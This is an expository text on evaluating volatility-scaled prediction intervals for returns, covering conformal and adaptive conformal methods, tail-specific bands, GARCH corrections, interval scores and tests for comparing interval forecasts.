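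The formula uses $n+1$ because the next return adds an eleventh score. If all eleven scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 9/11 chance, or 81.8 percent, of being among the nine smallest. This holds for any continuous distribution, however heavy its tails.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 250 independent scores, the true coverage of a 95 percent band varies across calibration sets with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points.

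Volatility clustering can break exchangeability. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, give the example of a calibration set from a calm market followed by a test in a turbulent one. The new errors are larger than the old ones, so their ranks are no longer random and the band is too narrow. Dividing the errors by predicted volatility corrects this only to the extent that the forecast captures the change. Stocker and colleagues also show that coverage falls only slightly short of its target when the data's distribution is stable and dependence fades quickly, so a lasting change in the distribution is a greater threat to coverage than short-lived dependence.

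### Adjusting the band after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference adds feedback. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate $p$ with a working rate $p_t$, which they update after each outcome:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \gamma\,(p - I_t).$$

Here $I_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a success, and the step size $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. The band for day $t$ uses the $1-p_t$ quantile of past scores, so a lower working rate means a wider band.

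With $p = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.475 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.025. If the scores have the quantiles of a normal distribution, one miss moves the multiple from 1.96 to 2.00. It takes 19 successes to bring the working rate back to its level before the miss.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after $T$ forecasts the average miss rate satisfies

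$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t - p\right| \le \frac{\max(p_1,\,1-p_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the working rate $p_t$ stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. If $p_t$ falls below zero, the band becomes infinitely wide, so the next outcome is a success and $p_t$ rises. If it goes above 1, the band is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and $p_t$ falls. Adding up all the updates gives $p_{T+1} - p_1 = \gamma\sum(p - I_t)$, and since the left side is bounded, the sum on the right is too. This holds however returns behave.

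If the working rate starts at 0.05 and $\gamma = 0.005$, the bound is 191/$T$. After 250 days it is 76 percentage points, which is useless. It falls to 19 points after 1,000 days and 1.9 points after 10,000 days, or about 40 years. Raising the step $\gamma$ to 0.05 lowers the bound to 20/$T$ but makes the band erratic. A single miss would raise the multiple from 1.96 to 3.02, and a second miss the next day would make the band infinitely wide for about 18 days.

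The actual rate is usually much closer to its target than the bound requires. Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, simulated 500 series of 3,000 normally distributed observations in which each value depends on the one before. Adaptive bands with a 90 percent target and $\gamma = 0.005$ had an average success rate of 90.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across the series.

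### Why the rate is weak evidence for the volatility model

That standard deviation is too small for independent misses, which would give 0.5 percentage points over 3,000 forecasts. Ordinary normal bands in the same simulation had 0.6. Setting the multiple from past errors makes the success rate vary less than a perfect forecast's would, so the binomial standard error no longer applies. Adaptive bands will almost always pass Kupiec's likelihood-ratio test in a long sample, whatever volatility forecast they use.

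Even without feedback, when the multiple is set from past errors, the success rate does not show whether predicted volatility is wrong by a constant factor. If predicted volatility is always 10 percent too low, every past standardised return is too large by a factor of 1/0.9. The multiple grows by the same factor, so the band is the same as correct forecasts would have given.

The success rate can also match its target when the forecast ignores changes in volatility. In the toy market with turbulent Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, suppose a forecaster predicts the same volatility every day. With a long record of past errors, the conformal 95 percent band is about ±69 percent. It covers 95 percent of returns over the week, but misses 8.3 percent of returns on turbulent days and almost none on calm days.

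In an extreme case, a forecaster could achieve a 95 percent success rate without forecasting anything. Issuing an infinitely wide band on 19 days and an empty one on the twentieth, and repeating this forever, gives exactly that rate at the end of every cycle. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a predictor as a baseline to show how little it takes to achieve the target average rate.

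Feedback also reacts slowly when volatility jumps. Suppose true volatility doubles while predicted volatility and the past scores do not change. A 95 percent band then misses 33 percent of returns. With $\gamma = 0.005$, and ignoring random variation, the miss rate takes about 45 trading days to fall to 16 percent. In that time the band misses about 11 returns instead of two. An EWMA with $\lambda = 0.94$ would close 94 percent of the gap between predicted and true variance over the same period. Adding the new errors to the past scores would speed up the recovery.

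If the market then calms down, the working miss rate is still only 0.5 percent, so the band covers 99.5 percent of returns. This excess coverage takes about 140 trading days to halve. The feedback therefore offsets the misses of a crisis with extra coverage in the calm that follows, and neither is visible in the average. Han and Lin's intervals, which were also adjusted slightly after each outcome, had coverage that was on target overall but far below target in turbulent markets.

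The volatility model matters much more for success rates over shorter periods. Gibbs and Candès built 90 percent intervals for the squared daily returns of individual stocks, using a GARCH(1,1) model refitted every day on the last 1,250 days, and measured the success rate over moving windows of 500 days. On four stocks where a fixed miss rate had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis, the success rate with an adaptive miss rate stayed within the range that independent misses would produce. It swung much more widely when they stopped dividing the errors by the predicted variance, although the bound on the long-run average is the same in both cases.

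### When a guaranteed average is useful

The guarantee is still useful when a forecaster has to use volatility figures from a supplier who doesn't disclose the model, or when the market has just changed in an unknown way. Any band that relies on a model could then be wrong indefinitely, whereas feedback from past errors eventually corrects the average success rate. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual conformal one, but it holds under arbitrary changes in the data. A bank whose capital requirement depends on its number of exceptions also has a direct reason to control that average.

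The long-run coverage guarantee can make intervals less accurate when the market is stable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, note that the number of misses varies by chance even with perfect intervals. A method that keeps the number closer to its target than chance would must sometimes widen or narrow a band that was already right. They prove that the guarantee need not slow the rate at which a method learns to give correct coverage on each date if the permitted error in average coverage shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. A tighter limit makes a larger total error unavoidable. Their own method uses ordinary split conformal bands and intervenes only when the number of misses is about to break the limit, while adaptive conformal inference with a constant step changes the band every day, even when it is already right.

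Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, compared split conformal, ordinary normal and adaptive intervals on more than 3,000 series of monthly sales. All three reached their 90 percent target, but the adaptive intervals did worst on a score that combines width and misses. This result may not hold for returns, because a market with abrupt changes could reverse the order.

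### Correcting the scale of pretrained models

Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, tested whether it is better to model volatility or to rely on conformal methods. They used three pretrained forecasting models, Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM, on four daily series: bike rentals in Washington, the flow of the Colorado River, electricity demand in New York State, and nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) in Pasadena. None of the series is a financial return, but their forecast errors also cluster. The success rate of the models' 80 percent intervals for bike rentals was roughly 80 percent overall but fell below 60 percent in some stretches of 100 forecasts.

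The correction treats the forecasting model's stated uncertainty as a first estimate of volatility. Each model gives nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and Cho and Matteson find the normal standard deviation that fits these best. They divide past forecast errors by this standard deviation and fit a GARCH-type model to the last 256 scaled errors. If the GARCH-type model predicts that the next scaled error will have a standard deviation of 1.3, they increase the forecasting model's standard deviation by 30 percent. The interval's edges come from a normal or skewed t distribution, whichever worked better on the most recent fifth of the 256 scaled errors.

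To measure local accuracy, they compute the success rate $c_j$ in each of the $M$ possible windows of 100 consecutive forecasts, and then the typical distance from the target:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(c_j - 0.8)^2}.$$

Even perfect intervals would show some error. If misses are independent, the success rate in 100 forecasts has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100}$, or 4 percentage points, so we should expect an error of that size from perfect one-day forecasts. The next table gives the error in percentage points for forecasts one to four days ahead, averaged over the three models.

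| Series | No correction | Adaptive conformal | Quantile tracking | EnbPI | SPCI | GARCH correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 7.8 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 4.9 |
| River flow | 10.1 | 19.5 | 18.5 | 22.3 | 18.2 | 6.1 |
| Electricity | 8.8 | 15.5 | 12.1 | 16.4 | 13.2 | 5.2 |
| NO₂ | 8.1 | 15.6 | 9.9 | 17.6 | 16.7 | 6.4 |

Quantile tracking adjusts the interval's half-width by a fixed step after each outcome, rather than the working miss rate. EnbPI takes quantiles from a moving window of recent errors, and SPCI predicts the quantiles of the next error from the last 20 errors.

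The GARCH correction's error was close to the 4 points expected of a perfect forecast. Across all horizons up to 16 days, it had the lowest error in 34 of 36 combinations of series, model and horizon. Adaptive conformal inference had overall success rates between 77.3 and 81.1 percent at one to four days, but its local errors were two to five times those of perfect intervals. On the river data, its overall success rate was almost exactly on target, but its rate in any 100 forecasts was typically about 20 points off.

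The uncorrected intervals had lower errors than all four conformal methods in 35 of the 36 combinations. This is probably because the conformal methods used raw forecast errors, without the model's estimate of how uncertain each forecast was. Gibbs and Candès had already found that unscaled errors make local coverage much worse. If that explanation is right, the comparison favours the GARCH correction, and adaptive conformal inference would have done better with scaled errors.

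The step size also matters. When Cho and Matteson doubled the step of quantile tracking, its error on the NO₂ data fell to 6.3 points at one to four days, about the same as the GARCH correction's, and was lower than the correction's at longer horizons. On the other three series, its error was still much larger than the correction's. They tried no larger step, but the error had usually fallen with each increase, so a larger step might have done better.

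Cho and Matteson's theoretical argument concerns the first forecast after a jump in volatility. Quantile tracking responds only to whether the last interval missed, so a narrow miss and a miss by ten standard deviations widen the next interval equally. A GARCH model uses the squared error. They prove that the GARCH model's next interval is closer to the correct width than quantile tracking's if the jump is large enough and the first error after it is typical of the new volatility.

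The correction did less well when the target coverage was higher. Its 95 percent intervals covered 91.2 to 94.2 percent of outcomes at one to four days, compared with 93.9 to 95.1 percent for adaptive conformal inference. The correction's local errors were still smaller, but a user who cares most about the average rate of rare misses might prefer the conformal intervals. For financial returns, the correction would probably help less if the band already used a GARCH forecast.

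A low rolling error isn't proof of good forecasts either. A forecaster who keeps issuing four infinitely wide intervals followed by an empty one has exactly 80 successes in every window of 100. The rolling error is therefore zero, which is lower than perfect intervals would achieve.

### A separate guarantee for each tail

The usual conformal band doesn't distinguish large gains from large losses, so its guarantee covers only the total miss rate. Cuonzo and Deliu instead build two one-sided bands, each with its own target miss rate. They set the lower edge from the ranked values of $-z_t$ and the upper edge from those of $z_t$. In the adaptive version, only misses below the band adjust the lower edge and only misses above it adjust the upper edge, so the bound of Gibbs and Candès applies to each tail separately.

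The test used simulated series with heavy tails and a strong skew towards losses, 90 percent bands, and either absolute or signed standardised errors as scores. The target was for 5 percent of outcomes to fall above the band and 5 percent below it.

| Method | Success rate (percent) | Misses below (percent) | Misses above (percent) | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, both tails together | 90.1 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 2.31 |
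| Adaptive, each tail separately | 90.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.75 |

The success rates are almost equal, but large losses fell below the ordinary band's lower edge twice as often as a 95 percent value at risk allows. Correcting this made the band 19 percent wider. When the simulated errors were symmetric, treating the tails separately made the band only about 2 percent wider.

Cuonzo and Deliu also applied the method to daily returns on three exchange-traded funds: SPY, which follows the S&P 500, from 2018 to 2025, and the leveraged Nasdaq fund TQQQ and the energy fund XLE from 2019 to 2021. They started from a GARCH(1,1) model with t-distributed errors and aimed for a 10 percent miss rate in each tail. For all three funds, both the GARCH model alone and the ordinary conformal bands had too many misses below and too few above. The separate bands came closest to the target for losses.

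They point out that their method secures the miss rate by design, while Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests check it afterwards. The guarantee covers the long-run rate in each tail, but it does not prevent misses from clustering in a crisis. Christoffersen's test also checks whether misses are independent.

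## How can intervals with similar success rates be compared?

A fair comparison has to consider the width of the bands as well as their coverage. The forecaster described earlier, who issues infinitely wide bands on 95 percent of days and empty ones on the rest, meets a 95 percent coverage target exactly.

### Width and its limits

Forecasters call the narrowness of intervals sharpness. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues) calls a method sharp if its intervals are shorter on average than those of a naive forecast, such as one based on the long-run climate record. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) sets the aim of maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which for intervals means choosing the narrowest among those with correct coverage.

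In the toy market, where volatility is 40 percent on three days of the week and 10 percent on the other two, a fixed band must be 138.5 percentage points wide to cover 95 percent of returns. A band that uses the weekday is 156.8 points wide on turbulent days and 39.2 on calm ones, which averages 109.8. Both cover 95 percent of returns over the week, but the second is 21 percent narrower on average because the forecaster used more information.

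Comparing average widths can still mislead. Suppose a third forecaster sets the band at ±71.6 percent on turbulent days and ±24.4 percent on calm ones. The success rate is again 95 percent, and the average width is only 105.4 points, less than for the correct band. The average is lower because the band gives up coverage on turbulent days, when extra coverage requires a lot of width, and adds it on calm days, when it requires little. The band misses 7.4 percent of returns on turbulent days and 1.5 percent on calm ones. A narrower band is therefore better only if its coverage is correct on each date, not just on average.

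If every forecaster uses the same multiple $k$, the average interval width is $2k$ times the average predicted volatility. A model can then score better on width by predicting too little volatility.

### The interval score

The interval score combines width and misses in one number. Let $l$ and $u$ be the edges of the band, $r$ the return and $\alpha$ one minus nominal coverage (the same quantity as the promised miss rate $p$, and unrelated to the $\alpha$ in a GARCH model). The score is

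$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(\text{distance from } r \text{ to the nearest edge, if } r \text{ is outside}),$$

and lower is better. For a 90 percent band, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each percentage point of a miss costs 20 points. A band of ±2 percent scores 4 on a quiet day. If the return is −3 percent, it misses by one point and scores 4 + 20 = 24. A band of ±3 percent scores 6 on both days, because a return exactly on the edge counts as a success.

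The narrower band scores 2 points better on each quiet day and 18 points worse on each bad one. If these are the only two kinds of day, the bands have the same average score when one day in ten is bad, which is the target miss rate. If bad days are rarer, the narrower band has the better average.

The expected score is lowest for the equal-tailed interval, which leaves a probability of $\alpha/2$ on each side. Moving the upper edge out by a small distance adds that distance to the width every day, but reduces the penalty by $2/\alpha$ times that distance whenever the return is above the edge. The move lowers the expected score as long as the chance of such a return is more than $\alpha/2$. The same reasoning applies to the lower edge. Because it also applies separately on each date, a forecaster who uses all the available information has the lowest expected score.

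The same band minimizes other scores too. But Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) prove in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that the interval score is essentially the only one of these that treats the two tails alike and doesn't change when the band and the outcome shift by the same amount.

The expected scores for the toy market are as follows. The last band uses the weekday correctly but is based on a volatility estimate that is 10 percent too low.

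| 95 percent band | Success rate (percent) | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 95.0 | 138.5 | 171.0 |
| Correct weekday volatility | 95.0 | 109.8 | 130.9 |
| Narrowest with 95 percent overall | 95.0 | 105.4 | 134.4 |
| Weekday volatility 10 percent too low | 92.2 | 98.8 | 133.8 |

The fixed band has a higher success rate than the last band but a much worse score. Its extra successes come from being far too wide on calm days, and its misses on turbulent days are large.

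The score has the same units as the return, so in an average over many assets the most volatile ones carry the most weight. For a 99 percent interval, each percentage point by which a return falls outside the interval adds 200 percentage points to the score, so the comparison can depend on a few days.

### Testing a difference in scores

Two models' average scores can differ by chance. To test the difference, an analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on each day and divides the average difference by its standard error. Both models tend to score badly on the same days, so subtracting day by day cancels much of that common variation.

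The daily differences may also depend on one another, for example when large misses cluster. *Testing the Tests*, a simulation study, points out that Student's t-test and the ordinary bootstrap do not account for this dependence. The Diebold–Mariano test, which is popular in economics, accounts for it by including the covariances between neighbouring days in the standard error, as in the formula for overlapping returns.

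The amount of data the test needs depends on the fault. Suppose returns are normal and one of two 90 percent bands uses a predicted volatility that is 10 percent too low. Its expected score is only 1.5 percent worse than the correct band's. The average score difference is about 0.9 standard errors after 250 days and reaches two after about 1,100 days. This fault shows up sooner in the success rate, which is 86.1 percent instead of 90, a gap of two standard errors after 250 days.

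The reverse holds for the fixed band in the toy market. A test of its success rate cannot detect the fault, but after 250 days its score would differ from the correct band's by more than seven standard errors. A good score test therefore complements a coverage test but doesn't replace it.

### Scoring predicted volatility directly

When every model uses the same multiple and the same mean, the bands differ only in predicted volatility, so the analyst can score that instead. A suitable score for day $t$ is

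$$\ln\hat\sigma_t^2 + \frac{(r_t-m_t)^2}{\hat\sigma_t^2},$$

which is the quantity that a normal GARCH fit minimises in total. Its expected value is lowest when the predicted variance equals the true one. Every return affects this score, whereas the penalty in the interval score depends only on returns outside the band. With normal returns, the difference caused by a volatility forecast 10 percent too low reaches two standard errors after about 740 days instead of 1,100. Heavy tails make squared returns noisier and reduce this advantage. An analyst with intraday data can replace the squared return with the more precise realised variance.

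The best volatility forecast doesn't always give the best band. If standardised returns follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the 99 percent bands use the normal multiple, a model that overstates volatility by 21 percent would get the best interval score, because the overstatement makes up for a multiple that is too small. The accurate model would still get the best variance score. A forecaster who can change the multiple should choose the volatility model first and then correct the multiple.

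### Is there a fair way to compare intervals at all?

Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, argue that comparing intervals is a difficult and perhaps unsolvable problem. They imagine a researcher who receives two long series of intervals and knows only their nominal coverage. A 90 percent interval might leave out 5 percent of outcomes on each side, or 2 percent on one side and 8 percent on the other, and the researcher doesn't know which the forecaster intended.

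If both series of intervals have the correct success rate and independent misses, Askanazi and colleagues endorse the usual advice to prefer the shorter intervals. If either has the wrong rate, the researcher must weigh width against coverage. Askanazi and colleagues argue that any penalty that does this should have its lowest expected value for the shortest interval with correct coverage, and that the researcher should be able to calculate it without knowing the true distribution or the quantiles behind the intervals. They find that none of the popular penalties meets both conditions in general.

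The simplest penalty rises with a band's width and falls by a fixed amount for each success. Suppose it adds 0.1 per percentage point of width and subtracts 1 per success. For normal returns, a correct 90 percent band then has an average penalty of $0.329\sigma - 0.9$, which is above zero once volatility exceeds 2.7 percent. A band with no width has a penalty of zero, so forecasters would score better in turbulent markets by reporting one, a result known as Casella's paradox.

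A fixed penalty for each percentage point of missing coverage doesn't make intervals comparable, because the right penalty depends on the distribution and the coverage level. Going from 95 to 94 percent coverage makes an interval 4 percent narrower for a normal distribution and 6 percent narrower for a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Going from 99 to 98 percent makes the normal interval 10 percent narrower.

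The interval score fails their first condition when the distribution is lopsided. In their example, outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and are most likely near 0. The shortest 75 percent interval starts at 0 and is 0.13 wide. A second interval is 0.19 wide and covers only 70 percent of outcomes, yet it has a better (lower) expected score, 0.26 against 0.29. This is because the expected score is best when the endpoints are at the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles, and the second interval's endpoints are closer to them.

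Brehmer and Gneiting reply that forecasters should aim for the equal-tailed interval, for which the interval score is the right measure. They prove that for practically relevant classes of distributions, no score reliably leads forecasters to report their shortest interval, so the difficulty comes from choosing that interval as the target. However, their proof relies on distributions with gaps where no outcome can fall. They leave open whether a suitable score exists for mixtures of normal distributions, which are a more natural model of returns.

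The dispute matters little for most volatility-scaled bands. If the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the shortest interval and the equal-tailed one are the same. Askanazi and colleagues accept that the interval score meets both of their conditions when returns are normal. The objection matters when returns are skewed, but the forecaster can avoid it by stating which two quantiles the edges represent.

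Askanazi and colleagues prefer forecasters to publish full distributions, which Brehmer and Gneiting also regard as the gold standard. Askanazi and colleagues would score each distribution by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the outcome. For normal forecasts with the same mean, this score ranks models exactly as the variance score above does. But someone who has only a supplier's bands cannot calculate it without guessing the distribution behind them.

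### Exchange rates: coverage first, then width

Wang and Wu (2012), in *The Taylor Rule and Forecast Intervals for Exchange Rates*, first tested whether two models' success rates were equally far from the nominal 95 percent. If the test found no difference, they compared the intervals' average widths. They estimated standard errors that allow for dependence over time and took critical values from a bootstrap that resamples blocks of months.

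The data cover ten currencies against the dollar, mostly from 1973 to 2007, with about 200 monthly forecasts for each. The benchmark was a random walk, whose intervals come from the distribution of past exchange-rate changes. Wang and Wu's main model uses inflation, output and the real exchange rate, following the Taylor rule for how central banks set interest rates. At a horizon of 12 months, it beat the random walk on coverage for four currencies and on width for the other six. For the yen, both models had a success rate of 96.0 percent, but the Taylor-rule intervals were 17 percent narrower.

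The result for the British pound is much less convincing. The random walk covered 98.4 percent of outcomes and the Taylor-rule model only 88.2 percent, but the first test did not detect a difference in their accuracy. The model then won the second test because its intervals were 14 percent narrower. If exchange-rate changes were normally distributed, the random-walk intervals would still have covered about 96 percent of outcomes after being narrowed by 14 percent. The interval score might well have ranked the random walk first. Because 12-month forecasts made every month overlap heavily, the sample contains only about 16 separate years, so not detecting a difference in coverage is weak evidence that there is none.

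Wang and Wu also show how narrower intervals could help an investor who has bet against the Australian dollar. The random walk's one-year value at risk at the 97.5 percent level was on average 13 percent larger than the Taylor-rule model's, yet losses exceeded it more often, 12 times in 202 forecasts against 8. With correct forecasts, this would happen five times on average. The excess losses were also larger, averaging 34 percent of the value at risk for the random walk and 10 percent for the model. These forecasts also overlap, so the 12 misses may come from only a few episodes.

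### Comparing conditional coverage errors

Another approach compares how far each model's coverage is from nominal coverage under different conditions, without considering interval width. *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage an application to Growth-at-Risk* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2023, *Journal of Econometrics*) develops tests for this comparison. For each date, the method estimates the probability of a success from the outcomes on dates when the predictors had similar values. It then subtracts nominal coverage, applies a penalty such as the square, and averages over dates. The model with the lower average has more accurate conditional coverage.

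In the toy market, the fixed band covers 5 points too much on calm days and 3.3 points too little on turbulent ones. Its average squared error is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 11.1 = 16.7. The weekday band with volatility 10 percent too low covers 2.8 points too little every day, so its average squared error is 7.7. The second band therefore does better on this test, as it does on the interval score, although its overall success rate is further from the target.

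Corradi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not rule out useless forecasts when nominal coverage is close to 0 or 100 percent. For example, if a 99 percent value at risk is so large that losses never exceed it, its coverage is wrong by only one percentage point on every date. They suggest also looking at width, but value at risk has only one edge, so it has no width. The interval score is $2/\alpha$ times the sum of separate scores for the interval's two edges, so an analyst can use the lower edge's score for value at risk. Corradi and colleagues prefer to compare coverage because regulators set a probability, and a difference in coverage errors is easier to relate to that probability.

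Their tests need many forecasts to detect differences in the tails. In one simulation, the benchmark model used an irrelevant predictor and its rival used the right one. With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the test at the 10th percentile detected the difference in 10 percent of samples with 120 forecasts, 28 percent with 240 and 65 percent with 480. At the 30th percentile, the figures were 54, 97 and 100 percent.

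Corradi and colleagues then compared forecasts of growth-at-risk, a low percentile of future economic growth. The benchmark used an index of financial conditions from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and the alternative used stock-market volatility. They found no significant difference with 120 quarterly forecasts of GDP growth. With 360 monthly forecasts of industrial production one quarter ahead, a joint test at the 10th, 20th and 30th percentiles favoured stock-market volatility, with p-values between 5 and 8 percent depending on how the bootstrap allowed for dependence over time.
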